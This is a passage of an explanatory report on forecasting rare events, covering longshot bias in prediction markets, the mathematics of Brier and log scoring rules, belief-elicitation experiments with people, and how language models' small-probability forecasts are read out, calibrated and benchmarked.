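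Interest removed about 83% of the accuracy loss in the two-year markets and raised the share of wealth that the models put into them from 17% to 62%. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem. But he notes that markets of language models have produced smaller bubbles than human ones, so these traders may price contracts more accurately than people do. And an error of 0.72 percentage points, though small for most contracts, would make a 0.1% chance look like 0.8%.

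Locked-up money doesn't appear to be the main cause of longshot losses. If it were, longshots should lose less in event groups where traders can share collateral, which frees some of their money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on Polymarket weren't smaller in those groups. Counted by contract, longshots lost 7.8% where traders could share collateral and 5.9% where they couldn't. Counted by dollars, they lost 25.8% and 9.8%, respectively. Favorites should also have returned less where traders could share collateral, but they returned more.

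Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe caution that the comparison involves different events, so it doesn't show that sharing collateral makes losses worse. It also doesn't contradict Gebele and Matthes, who looked at the highest prices of nearly certain contracts at a given time before settlement. The return data combine contracts at all times before settlement, many of them close to it, when waiting costs little. Conversion could therefore bring the safest long-dated contracts closer to $1 even if most longshot losses still had other causes.

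The Kalshi data are harder to explain by the wait for settlement. Bürgi and colleagues used prices from no more than ten days before closing, and platforms often settle within hours of closing. At 4% a year, a ten-day wait raises the floor by about 0.1 cents, but a 5-cent Yes was overpriced by about 1.6 cents. Buyers of No would have to demand a return of more than 80% a year for the wait alone to justify that price.

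## What proper scoring rules reward when events are rare

A planner who wants to know the chance that the prime minister will leave office can ask a forecaster for a probability instead of using a market. Once the outcome is known, the planner grades the answer with a formula called a scoring rule. The grade can be money, points in a contest or, for a language model, a reward during training.

Ideally, a forecaster gets the best grade by being honest. Under the standard definition, a scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected grade than the forecaster's true belief (Healy 2026, *ExpEcon Methods*). It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected grade. Both definitions assume a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about the average grade.

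### Two proper rules and an improper one

Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance is *q* and reports *x*. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is (1 − *x*)² if the event happens and *x*² if it doesn't, and lower is better. The forecaster expects a score of

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The report affects only the term (*x* − *q*)², which is zero when *x* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore gives the best expected score, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

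The log score is ln *x* if the event happens and ln(1 − *x*) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The forecaster expects *q* ln *x* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *x*). As *x* rises, this changes at a rate of

*q*/*x* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *x*) = (*q* − *x*)/(*x*(1 − *x*)).

The expected score rises with *x* while *x* is below *q* and falls once *x* is above it, so it peaks at *x* = *q*. The log score is strictly proper too.

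A linear score looks just as sensible. It pays *x* if the event happens and 1 − *x* if it doesn't, so a forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens earns 0.8. But the expected payment is

*qx* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*x*.

This is a straight line in *x*. If *q* is below 50%, the line slopes down and the best report is 0; if *q* is above 50%, the best report is 1. A forecaster who believes 3% expects a score of 0.942 for reporting 3% and 0.97 for reporting 0. Grading by the absolute gap between report and outcome has the same flaw, since that gap is 1 minus the linear score. The linear score is useless for rare events, because someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 30% should both report 0.

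### A scoring rule as a bundle of bets

Proper scoring rules are closely related to event contracts. An exchange could offer a forecaster one Yes contract at each whole-cent price from 1 to 99 cents, and treat the forecaster's reported probability as an order to buy every contract with a lower price. Someone who believes 3% and reports 3% buys the contracts at 1 and 2 cents. Each is worth 3 cents on average, so the expected profit is 3 cents. Someone with the same belief who reports 10% also buys the contracts from 3 to 9 cents, which turns the expected profit into a loss of 18 cents. If they report 1%, they buy nothing. An honest report is best because the forecaster then buys every contract priced below their own probability and none priced above it.

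Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a bundle of this kind, with contracts at all prices between 0 and $1. Rules differ only in how many contracts they include at each price. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, interpret the penalty as how much worse the forecaster does than an investor who knows the outcome in advance. The forecaster loses the price *p* of each contract bought if the event doesn't happen, and misses a gain of 1 − *p* on each contract not bought if it does.

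Let *w*(*p*) be the number of contracts at price *p*, which can be a fraction. If *w*(*p*) is 2 at every price, the total penalties are

∫₀ˣ 2*p* d*p* = *x*² if the event doesn't happen, and

∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − *p*) d*p* = (1 − *x*)² if it does.

That is the Brier score, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives this derivation, leaving the log score as an exercise. With *w*(*p*) = 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), the same two integrals give −ln(1 − *x*) and −ln *x*, which are the log score with its sign reversed.

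Savage had described the same rules in 1971 in terms of a curve. Each possible report is a bet, and a straight line shows how the expected payment from that bet changes with the forecaster's belief. If the forecaster always picks the best bet, the expected payment follows the upper edge of all these lines. The rule is proper exactly when the lines are tangents to a convex curve, one that never bends downward. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the number of contracts at each price is the curve's second derivative there, which measures how sharply the curve bends. If every price has some contracts, the rule is strictly proper. If a rule had contracts only below 10 cents, a forecaster who believed 40% could report anything from 10% to 100% without changing their expected payment.

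The result of each contract in the bundle depends only on whether the report is above or below that contract's price. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate a proper score by asking only whether each of the forecaster's probabilities reaches a threshold, without seeing the probabilities themselves.

### Which market distortions disappear

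A scoring rule grades each forecast with a formula, so nobody has to take the other side of the forecaster's bets. The eight optimists who raised the price to 8 cents in Manski's model would each report 18%, without affecting anyone else's score. There is no fee or spread, and the minimum forecast can be set at 0.001% as easily as 1%.

A forecaster paid by a scoring rule also posts no collateral. If the payment comes on the same date whatever happens, a delay reduces all possible payments by the same factor, so the best report stays the same.

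Wrong rulings on whether an event happened remain a problem, because a scoring rule compares the reported probability with the recorded outcome. They shift the report with the best expected score away from the true probability by as much as they shift a contract's fair price.

### What a misreport costs near zero

The bundle also shows how much a forecaster loses by reporting *x* instead of *q*. Each contract with a price *p* between the two is a mistake that costs the difference between *p* and *q* on average. For a report that is too high, the total is

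cost = ∫ *w*(*p*)(*p* − *q*) d*p*, from *q* to *x*.

For the Brier score, this is (*x* − *q*)². For the log score, it is

*q* ln(*q*/*x*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *x*)),

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both results also hold for reports that are too low.

| True chance | Report | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
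| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Unlimited |

Each report in the first three rows is off by 0.9 percentage points, so the Brier penalty is the same. The first error hardly matters, but the other two could lead an insurer to charge ten times the right price or a tenth of it. The log penalty is 42 times as large in the second row as in the first, and 87 times as large in the third.

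The Brier and log scores differ because they have different numbers of contracts at low prices. The Brier score has 2 at every price, while the log score has 4 at 50 cents, about 100 at 1 cent and about 1,000 at 0.1 cents. The log score has as many contracts between 0.1 cents and 1 cent as between 50 and 91 cents. If *w*(*q*) is the number of contracts at price *q*, the penalty for an error *δ* that is small compared with *q* is roughly ½*w*(*q*)*δ*². This is *δ*² for the Brier score at any probability, and *δ*²/(2*q*(1 − *q*)) for the log score.

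If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says the event is impossible has an expected score of 0.01. The second score is only 1% worse, even though that forecast could lead a planner to ignore the danger.

When a test mixes rare events with common ones, errors on the rare ones barely affect the Brier score. Reporting 59% for a 50% event worsens the expected score as much as reporting 1% for a 0.1% event on 100 separate questions. Under the log score, it worsens the expected score only as much as making that rare-event error on about 2.4 questions.

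It would be natural to conclude from the table that the log score penalizes understating a risk more than overstating it. But the true chance in the third row is also ten times higher. If *q* is small and the report is *k* times too high, the log cost is approximately

*q*(*k* − 1 − ln *k*).

Under the logarithmic score, if an event has a small true chance *q*, reporting ten times *q* adds about 6.7*q* to the expected penalty, and reporting a tenth of *q* adds about 1.4*q*. For a true chance of 1%, reporting 10% adds 0.071 and reporting 0.1% adds 0.014, so the overestimate adds five times as much. When the errors are equal in percentage points, the underestimate adds more. Reporting 1.9% adds only 0.0026, about a fifth as much as reporting 0.1%.

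Two proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Suppose events happen 0.5% of the time, one forecaster always says 0.1%, and another always says 1%. The Brier score favors the first forecaster, who is off by 0.4 percentage points, over the second, who is off by 0.5. The log score favors the second, who is wrong by a factor of two rather than five. Both rules would give the best average score to someone who always said 0.5%, so knowing that a rule is proper doesn't tell us how it should rank the two wrong forecasts.

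### Rules that put more weight on rare events

The choice isn't limited to these two rules. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes the weights as a "knob" for choosing what to measure, and any positive weights give a proper rule. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes uneven weights for medical risk predictions, to reflect what different mistakes cost in practice. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses weights proportional to

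*p*^(*α* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1).

This is the Brier score when *α* and *β* are both 1, and it has the log score's weights when both are 0. Lowering only *α* shifts weight toward low probabilities.

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, scaling the weights to 0.75/√*p* makes the largest possible penalty 1, as it is for the Brier score. This rule has more contracts priced below 14 cents than the Brier score does, and fewer priced above. Reporting 1% for an event with a 0.1% probability raises the expected penalty by 0.00038, nearly five times as much as under the Brier score. The same 0.9-point error at 50% raises it by about half as much as under the Brier score. The penalty for reporting 0 is still limited if the event happens.

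Healy shows that if payments must stay between 0 and 1, the weights can add up to at most 2 over the whole range of prices, so extra weight near 0 means less weight elsewhere. The Brier score spreads this total evenly, so any other rule within these limits gives a weaker incentive for honesty at some probability. That is a good argument for the Brier score when nobody knows in advance which probabilities will matter. It is less convincing for rare events, because the Brier score treats a one-point error at 1% as no worse than a one-point error at 50%.

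Another argument comes from Selten, who proved in 1998 that the Brier score, up to scaling, is the only proper rule that meets three further conditions. One is that the penalty must stay the same if the true and reported probabilities are swapped. Someone who cares about disasters may not want this, since mistaking a 1% risk for 0.1% can do far more harm than the reverse.

### An unlimited penalty and more noise

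The log score's weights add up to infinity, and its penalty for giving 0 to an event that happens is infinite. A betting interpretation makes this less arbitrary. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a bettor who divides all their wealth between the two outcomes of an event at even odds, putting a share *x* on Yes and the rest on No. Their wealth is multiplied by 2*x* if the event happens and by 2(1 − *x*) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is the log score plus a constant, so the bettor with the best average log score also has the fastest long-run growth in wealth. A bettor who reports 0 puts nothing on Yes and loses everything if the event happens.

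Suppose two bettors face 100 events that each have a 1% chance, and one of the events happens. The bettor who reported 0.1% each time ends up with about a quarter as much money as the one who reported 1%. The 0.1% bettor does slightly better on each of the 99 events that don't happen, but has a tenth as much money on the one that does.

If the penalty is unlimited, one answer of "0%" can ruin an average over thousands of questions, even if the event didn't happen and the question was wrongly resolved as "yes". Users of the log score therefore set a minimum probability. Tammet and colleagues raise any forecast below one in a million to that level, which caps the penalty at 13.8. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a capped log score by averaging over many decision thresholds and leaving out those closest to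 0 and 1.

The cutoff also removes all the contracts below it. If the cutoff is 1%, reports of 0%, 0.1% and 1% all get the same score, so the rule no longer rewards forecasters for distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The cutoff must therefore be well below the smallest probability that matters to the user.

Rounding creates a similar problem. If forecasters must answer in whole percentages, one who believes an event has a 0.3% chance does best under the Brier score by answering 0%, which makes a possible event look impossible. Under a log score with no cap on its penalty, the best answer is 1%, more than three times what the forecaster believes.

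The log score also varies more between questions than the Brier score does. For an honest forecaster of 1% events, the standard deviation per question is 0.46 for the log score and 0.10 for the Brier score. When one of these events happens, the forecaster loses 4.6 points under the log score, as much as for 458 events that don't happen.

The log score's larger penalties don't always make it easier to identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true chance, another always gives ten times or a tenth of it, and both answer the same 500 independent questions. The table shows how often the worse forecaster would score better by luck.

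| True chance | Wrong forecaster says | Wrong one ahead, Brier | Wrong one ahead, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.0% |

In this comparison, the scores under each rule depend only on how many of the 500 events happen. The forecaster who says 0.1% gets the better Brier score if at most two happen, but the better log score only if at most one does. The log score is therefore less likely than the Brier score to favor someone who understates a risk, but more likely to favor someone who overstates it. If each event has a 0.1% chance, an average of only half an event will happen in 500 questions, and no scoring rule can make up for having so little data.

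### How people respond to proper rules

The proofs of properness assume that forecasters maximize their average grade. People who earn money from a scoring rule may not, most simply because they are risk-averse. Suppose a forecaster earns $1 minus the Brier score and values money by its square root, so that $4 is worth only twice as much as $1. If they believe the probability is 1% and think only about this payment, their best report is about 3.6%. Reporting 3.6% instead of 1% slightly lowers their average payment but makes the payment much larger if the event happens.

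A risk-averse trader can reduce risk by buying fewer contracts. A forecaster paid by a scoring rule can't choose the stake, and can reduce risk only by moving the reported probability toward 50%, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens. Small payments weaken this incentive if people consider them together with the rest of their wealth, since hardly anyone needs to protect their wealth against losing a dollar.

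A cleverer solution is to reward a better score with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, as Hossain and Okui propose in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, someone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however they feel about risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this method with students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn at random. The students were told the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and only had to repeat it. A report of *x* gave them a 1 − (1 − *x*)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red, and a 1 − *x*² chance if it was blue. The researchers told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. They also showed one group the exact chances of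 winning for any report the students considered.

Seeing the numbers made the students report falsely more often, 41.5% of the time compared with 21.7% in the group that didn't see them. When the true chance wasn't 50%, students who saw the numbers moved 28.3% of their reports toward the middle, compared with 5.8% for those who didn't. Another group started without the numbers and learned from feedback what chances their reports had earned them. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

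The likely reason is that a false report greatly raises the chance of winning if the unlikely outcome happens, while barely lowering the overall chance. Someone who is 99% sure of red and reports 89% lowers their chance of winning from 99.99% to 98.79% if the urn is red, but raises it from 2% to 21% if it is blue. Their overall chance falls by just one percentage point. Many students apparently compared the two changes without weighting them by how likely each urn was. When other students got a calculator that did the weighting, the pull toward the middle disappeared, though about a third of their reports were still false. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, since students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who gave them. Danz and colleagues also found no such link when they tested the ordinary Brier score.

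Such errors can change a study's conclusions. In a separate experiment, Danz and colleagues asked men and women how likely they were to have won a contest in their group. Men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women with the same results when the numbers were left out, but the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically clear when they were included.

None of the known chances was below 20%, so the experiment doesn't measure how people report rare events. The pull toward the middle was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%, which suggests that it might be even stronger near 0. The incentive to be honest is also weaker there, because with an $8 prize, reporting 1% when the chance is 0.1% costs less than a tenth of a cent on average. But when evidence showed students which urn it was, 84.5% of their reports were exactly 0 or 100%, so certainty seems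 easier to report than a small doubt.

Healy favors breaking the bundle into separate choices. In row 1 of a list, a person chooses between $8 if the event happens and a 1% chance of $8. In row 2, the alternative is a 2% chance, and so on up to 100%. One randomly selected row determines the payoff. This is the Brier score in another form, but people only have to choose the better option in each row, without combining chances across outcomes. For rare events, the list would need much finer steps, because someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 0.9% would make the same choice in every row.

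Asking people without paying for their answers may work about as well. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several of these payment methods with unpaid questions in an online experiment. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the methods' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data.

Risk aversion, the wish for protection and trouble with combining probabilities are human traits. A program that maximizes its average score gains nothing by moving a 1% estimate toward 50%, whether or not it has seen the payment table. The other difficulties come from the mathematics and would affect any forecaster: the Brier score's tiny penalties near 0, the log score's unlimited ones, the need for a cutoff, wrong rulings and the shortage of events that happen. The Brier score is a particular problem for a program that learns by improving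 its score, because correcting a 1% estimate to 0.1% would gain it only 0.000081, less than one-hundredth of the gain from correcting a 10-point error at 50%.

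## How language models express small probabilities, and how to test them

To apply a scoring rule to a language model, researchers first need a probability from it. They can take one from the model's internal calculations, ask the model to write one, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers. These methods often give different numbers, and each has its own limits near 0.

### Three ways to read a probability

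A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a model is asked to answer Yes or No to whether the prime minister will leave office by December 31. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 1.8% and "No" 58.2%, with the rest spread over other tokens, "Yes" has 3% of the combined probability of the two permitted answers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, read their final forecasts from a small model this way.

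Stated confidence is a probability the model writes out, such as "about a 3% chance". Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If 3 of 100 answers are Yes, the estimate is 3%.

The details of each method can rule out small probabilities altogether. In a token readout from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model completes "0." with a single digit *d*, and the confidence is

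Σ *P*(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05).

Even if the model puts all its probability on the digit 0, the result is 5%. A prompt that asks for whole percentages can't produce 0.3%. With 50 samples, the smallest frequency above zero is 2%, and an answer that the model gives 1% of the time doesn't appear at all in about 60% of sets of 50 samples.

Plain sampling is impractical for much rarer outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as products of larger ones. For example, three steps with a 1% chance each have a combined probability of one in a million. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start generating many answers and periodically shift sampling toward the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare output.

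Both methods measure how often a model writes something, such as a harmful reply, not how likely an event is in the world. The best one-word answer about the prime minister is No whether the chance is 3% or 30%, so a model trained to give the best answer may say No in all 100 samples, and its token probability for "Yes" may be close to zero. To get a forecast from repeated samples, researchers can ask for a probability each time and average the results.

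### The same answer with different probabilities

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. They collected answers from five open models on four sets of factual questions, then computed the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

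The first figure was usually too low and the second always too high, with an average calibration error of about 0.31 for each. Stated confidence had a larger error, 0.433. But in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of prompt determined whether the token probability or the stated confidence looked better calibrated.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model has usually settled on an answer by the end of this reasoning, so the answer's token probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

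Measuring agreement across repeated samples isn't reliably better than asking a model to state its confidence. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the share of five samples that agreed. Agreement had a lower calibration error for OpenAI's o3-mini (0.088 against 0.101) but a higher one for gpt-oss-20B (0.189 against 0.159). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did with the same number of samples.

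Training after the initial stage often concentrates a model's answers on a single favorite, which is one reason unlikely answers turn up less often than their real chances justify. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes this concentration. When a model trained with a correctness-only reward was sampled three times for a patient's diagnosis, only 62% of the answers in a set were distinct on average.

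Asking for a number can also make a model more overconfident. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases that called for uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number.

### Honesty and calibration

A stated probability is honest if it matches what the model's other signals imply, and calibrated if it matches how often such events happen. For example, a stated probability of 3% is honest but miscalibrated if the model's token probabilities and the average of its sampled forecasts also imply 3%, but such events happen only 0.5% of the time.

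A model's stated probabilities can also be calibrated but less informative than its internal signals. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible crises, a model that states 3% for every one is calibrated. But if its internal signals imply 60% for fifty of them and nearly 0 for the rest, the stated figure hides which crises are likely, the information most useful to a planner.

Recalibration can fix the first kind of error by turning every 3% into 0.5%, but it can't fix the second, because a formula whose only input is 3% can't distinguish the crises. The missing information may still be elsewhere in the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activations give better-calibrated probabilities than its stated forecasts, and that many forecasts are largely settled before the written reasoning begins.

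*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence follows how firmly it has committed to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right, including in reasoning models. By the definition above, the reports are therefore more honest than calibrated. But honesty is hard to test when the other signals differ from each other. Kim and Kang's token probabilities rose fivefold when the prompt changed, so a mismatch between a stated number and any one signal doesn't prove that the number is dishonest.

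### What training does to calibration

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Each prediction gets a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so accurate probabilities score best on average.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how pretraining could calibrate whole answers as well as single tokens. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives its top answer a 70% probability. Lowering those probabilities to 60% would improve its log score by about 0.023 per question. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would improve its score. It then assumes that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. An adjustment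 is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

More than 650 experiments tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each question. Nearly all models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. Calibration often failed on math problems when the models reasoned first, since they couldn't predict their answers in advance. Earlier evidence of calibration for single tokens included OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

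This is weaker support for small probabilities. The experiments checked only the probability of each model's most common answer, not the probabilities of the 1% alternatives. The incentive also shrinks near 0. Correcting a forecast from 0.1% to the true chance of 0.01% improves the average log score by only 0.0007, about a thirtieth of the gain in the 70% example.

Later training can undo the calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a method that still uses the log score, stayed fairly well calibrated. A version further trained on which of two answers people preferred was clearly miscalibrated.

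A correctness-only reward favors the most likely answer and does not depend on the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a Qwen2.5-7B model on factual questions, and Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, used it to train a Qwen3-8B model on math. Both groups then measured calibration on questions similar to the training questions and on unfamiliar kinds.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after | Token probability, after |
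|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, similar | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, similar | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The calibration errors fell on similar questions, but the first model did not necessarily become more cautious. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37 afterward, exactly what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% for every answer. On unfamiliar questions, where accuracy barely changed, the error rose. Adding a scoring rule to the reward reduces these errors.

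The errors were also large before this training. Pretraining calibrates the answers that a model samples because its objective scores the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. That objective doesn't score whether statements like "I am 90% sure" are right 90% of the time.

### Scores on events that settle later

The more relevant tests use questions whose outcomes are decided after the model's training data end, because confidence in a factual answer is not the same as a forecast. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduces a benchmark that uses only questions still open when forecasters submit. Half come from forecasting platforms and half from data series such as economic statistics. The main human comparison is with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

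AI models have quickly caught up with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best model in October 2025, a preview of Grok 4.20, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.102, and superforecasters led by 0.017. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. On Metaculus, another platform, professional forecasters still lead individual bots, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

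A model that matches superforecasters may still not beat the market. ForecastBench's question files include a recent market price for each platform question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by copying that price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

Other tests report ordinary Brier scores:

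- *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, averages ten forecasts and then adjusts the result. Its developers tested it on an early ForecastBench set and on heavily traded markets.
- Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions, a test called KalshiBench.
- Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions and no access to search. About half of the questions settled after the Claude models' training data ended.
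- Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to search and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026.

| Test | Questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench | 498 | AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | Superforecasters, 0.111 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench | 498 | OpenAI o3 | 0.122 | Superforecasters, 0.111 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, traded markets | 1,610 | AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | Market price, 0.111 |
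| Nel | 300 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | Always 40%, 0.240 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,502 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | Base rate, 0.216 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,502 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | Base rate, 0.216 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,587 | GPT-5.1 with search | 0.152 | None |

The base rate is the share of all questions that settled as Yes. A forecaster could give that number every time without reading the questions. Scores from different tests aren't comparable, because some questions are much easier than others. Scores also depend heavily on access to news. On 64 markets still open when the AIA Forecaster made its forecasts, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without.

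The two AIA tests in the table used events that had already happened, so searches could reveal the outcome. The developers estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed it, and that this hardly affected the score. *AI forecasting in 2026* is more skeptical of tests on past events in general.

### Forecasts near 0 and 1

An average score over all questions is a poor measure of accuracy for forecasts below 5% or above 95%, and few tests report those separately. Nel's unusually detailed breakdown, in steps of ten percentage points, appears to show extreme overconfidence. For example, events that GPT-5.2 gave a probability above 90% happened only 34% of the time.

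But this result probably comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", then told it that if it was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time. Four of the five models often seem to have instead given their confidence in whichever answer they chose. Nel's accuracy figures and F1 scores (which combine missed events and false alarms) imply how often each model answered "yes".

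| Model | Times it answered Yes | Times it gave more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 |

If GPT-5.2 answered No with 95% confidence, that implied a 5% chance of the event, but the test scored it as a 95% chance. Nel's conclusions that four of the models did worse than the base rate and that extra reasoning harms calibration are therefore unreliable. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, since its answers were wrong 28% of the time when its stated confidence was above 90%.

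Only the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 look usable as event probabilities. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5.4%, and seven of them (19%) happened. It gave 20 events a probability above 90%, averaging 94.6%, and 14 of them (70%) happened. Its forecasts were therefore too extreme at both ends. With so few forecasts, the true rate in the low group could be from about 10% to 35%, but a true rate of 5.4% is very unlikely.

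ForecastBench has many more extreme questions, since half of its market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 1. Dominus found that the average entry did worst relative to the market on these questions. Its Brier score relative to the market was 0.035 worse there than on questions priced near 50%. For the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013. We can't tell from these figures whether the forecasts were too extreme or too moderate.

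Other tests found that models overestimate the probability of rare events. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) examined Jev, a model that forecasts the Nasdaq-100 stock index. The average probability it gave to a fall of more than 10% was 24% with news headlines and 16% with only prices. Historically, such falls happened 4.2% of the time. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that when more capable models detect signs of growth, in an epidemic for example, they raise their estimates of extreme outcomes too far. This makes their forecasts better when the extreme outcome occurs, but worse in the more common cases when it doesn't.

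*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that all the selected models were better calibrated than the market in Prophet Arena, a continuously updated test of forecasts on market questions. The market's calibration error was 0.069. Calibration error is averaged over the whole range of probabilities, so it could still hide large relative errors near 0.

### Pushing forecasts outward

The AIA Forecaster's developers found that its forecasts stayed too close to 50%. They corrected this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022. In terms of odds,

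new odds = (old odds)^1.73.

This is Le's formula for market prices with *c* = 1 and a slope of 1.73, so it adjusts the system's forecasts as if they had a strong favorite-longshot bias. It turns 30% into 18.7%, 10% into 2.2%, 5% into 0.6% and 1% into 0.035%.

The correction lowered the Brier score on the 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.000024.

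The result is therefore good evidence for changing 30% to 19%, but almost none for changing 1% to one chance in 2,900. If the true chance were 1% when the model forecast 1%, the correction would make those forecasts 29 times too low but worsen their Brier score by only 0.00009. Their log score would worsen by 0.024, about as much as the 70% error worsened it in the pretraining example.

A year later, Yuan and colleagues, some from the same laboratory, found that the same kind of correction made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse, raising its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The models, searches and questions had all changed, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. Averaging may have created part of the original need for a correction, because one high forecast can pull up the average of many low ones. If nine forecasts are 0.1% and one is 10%, the average is about 1.1%.

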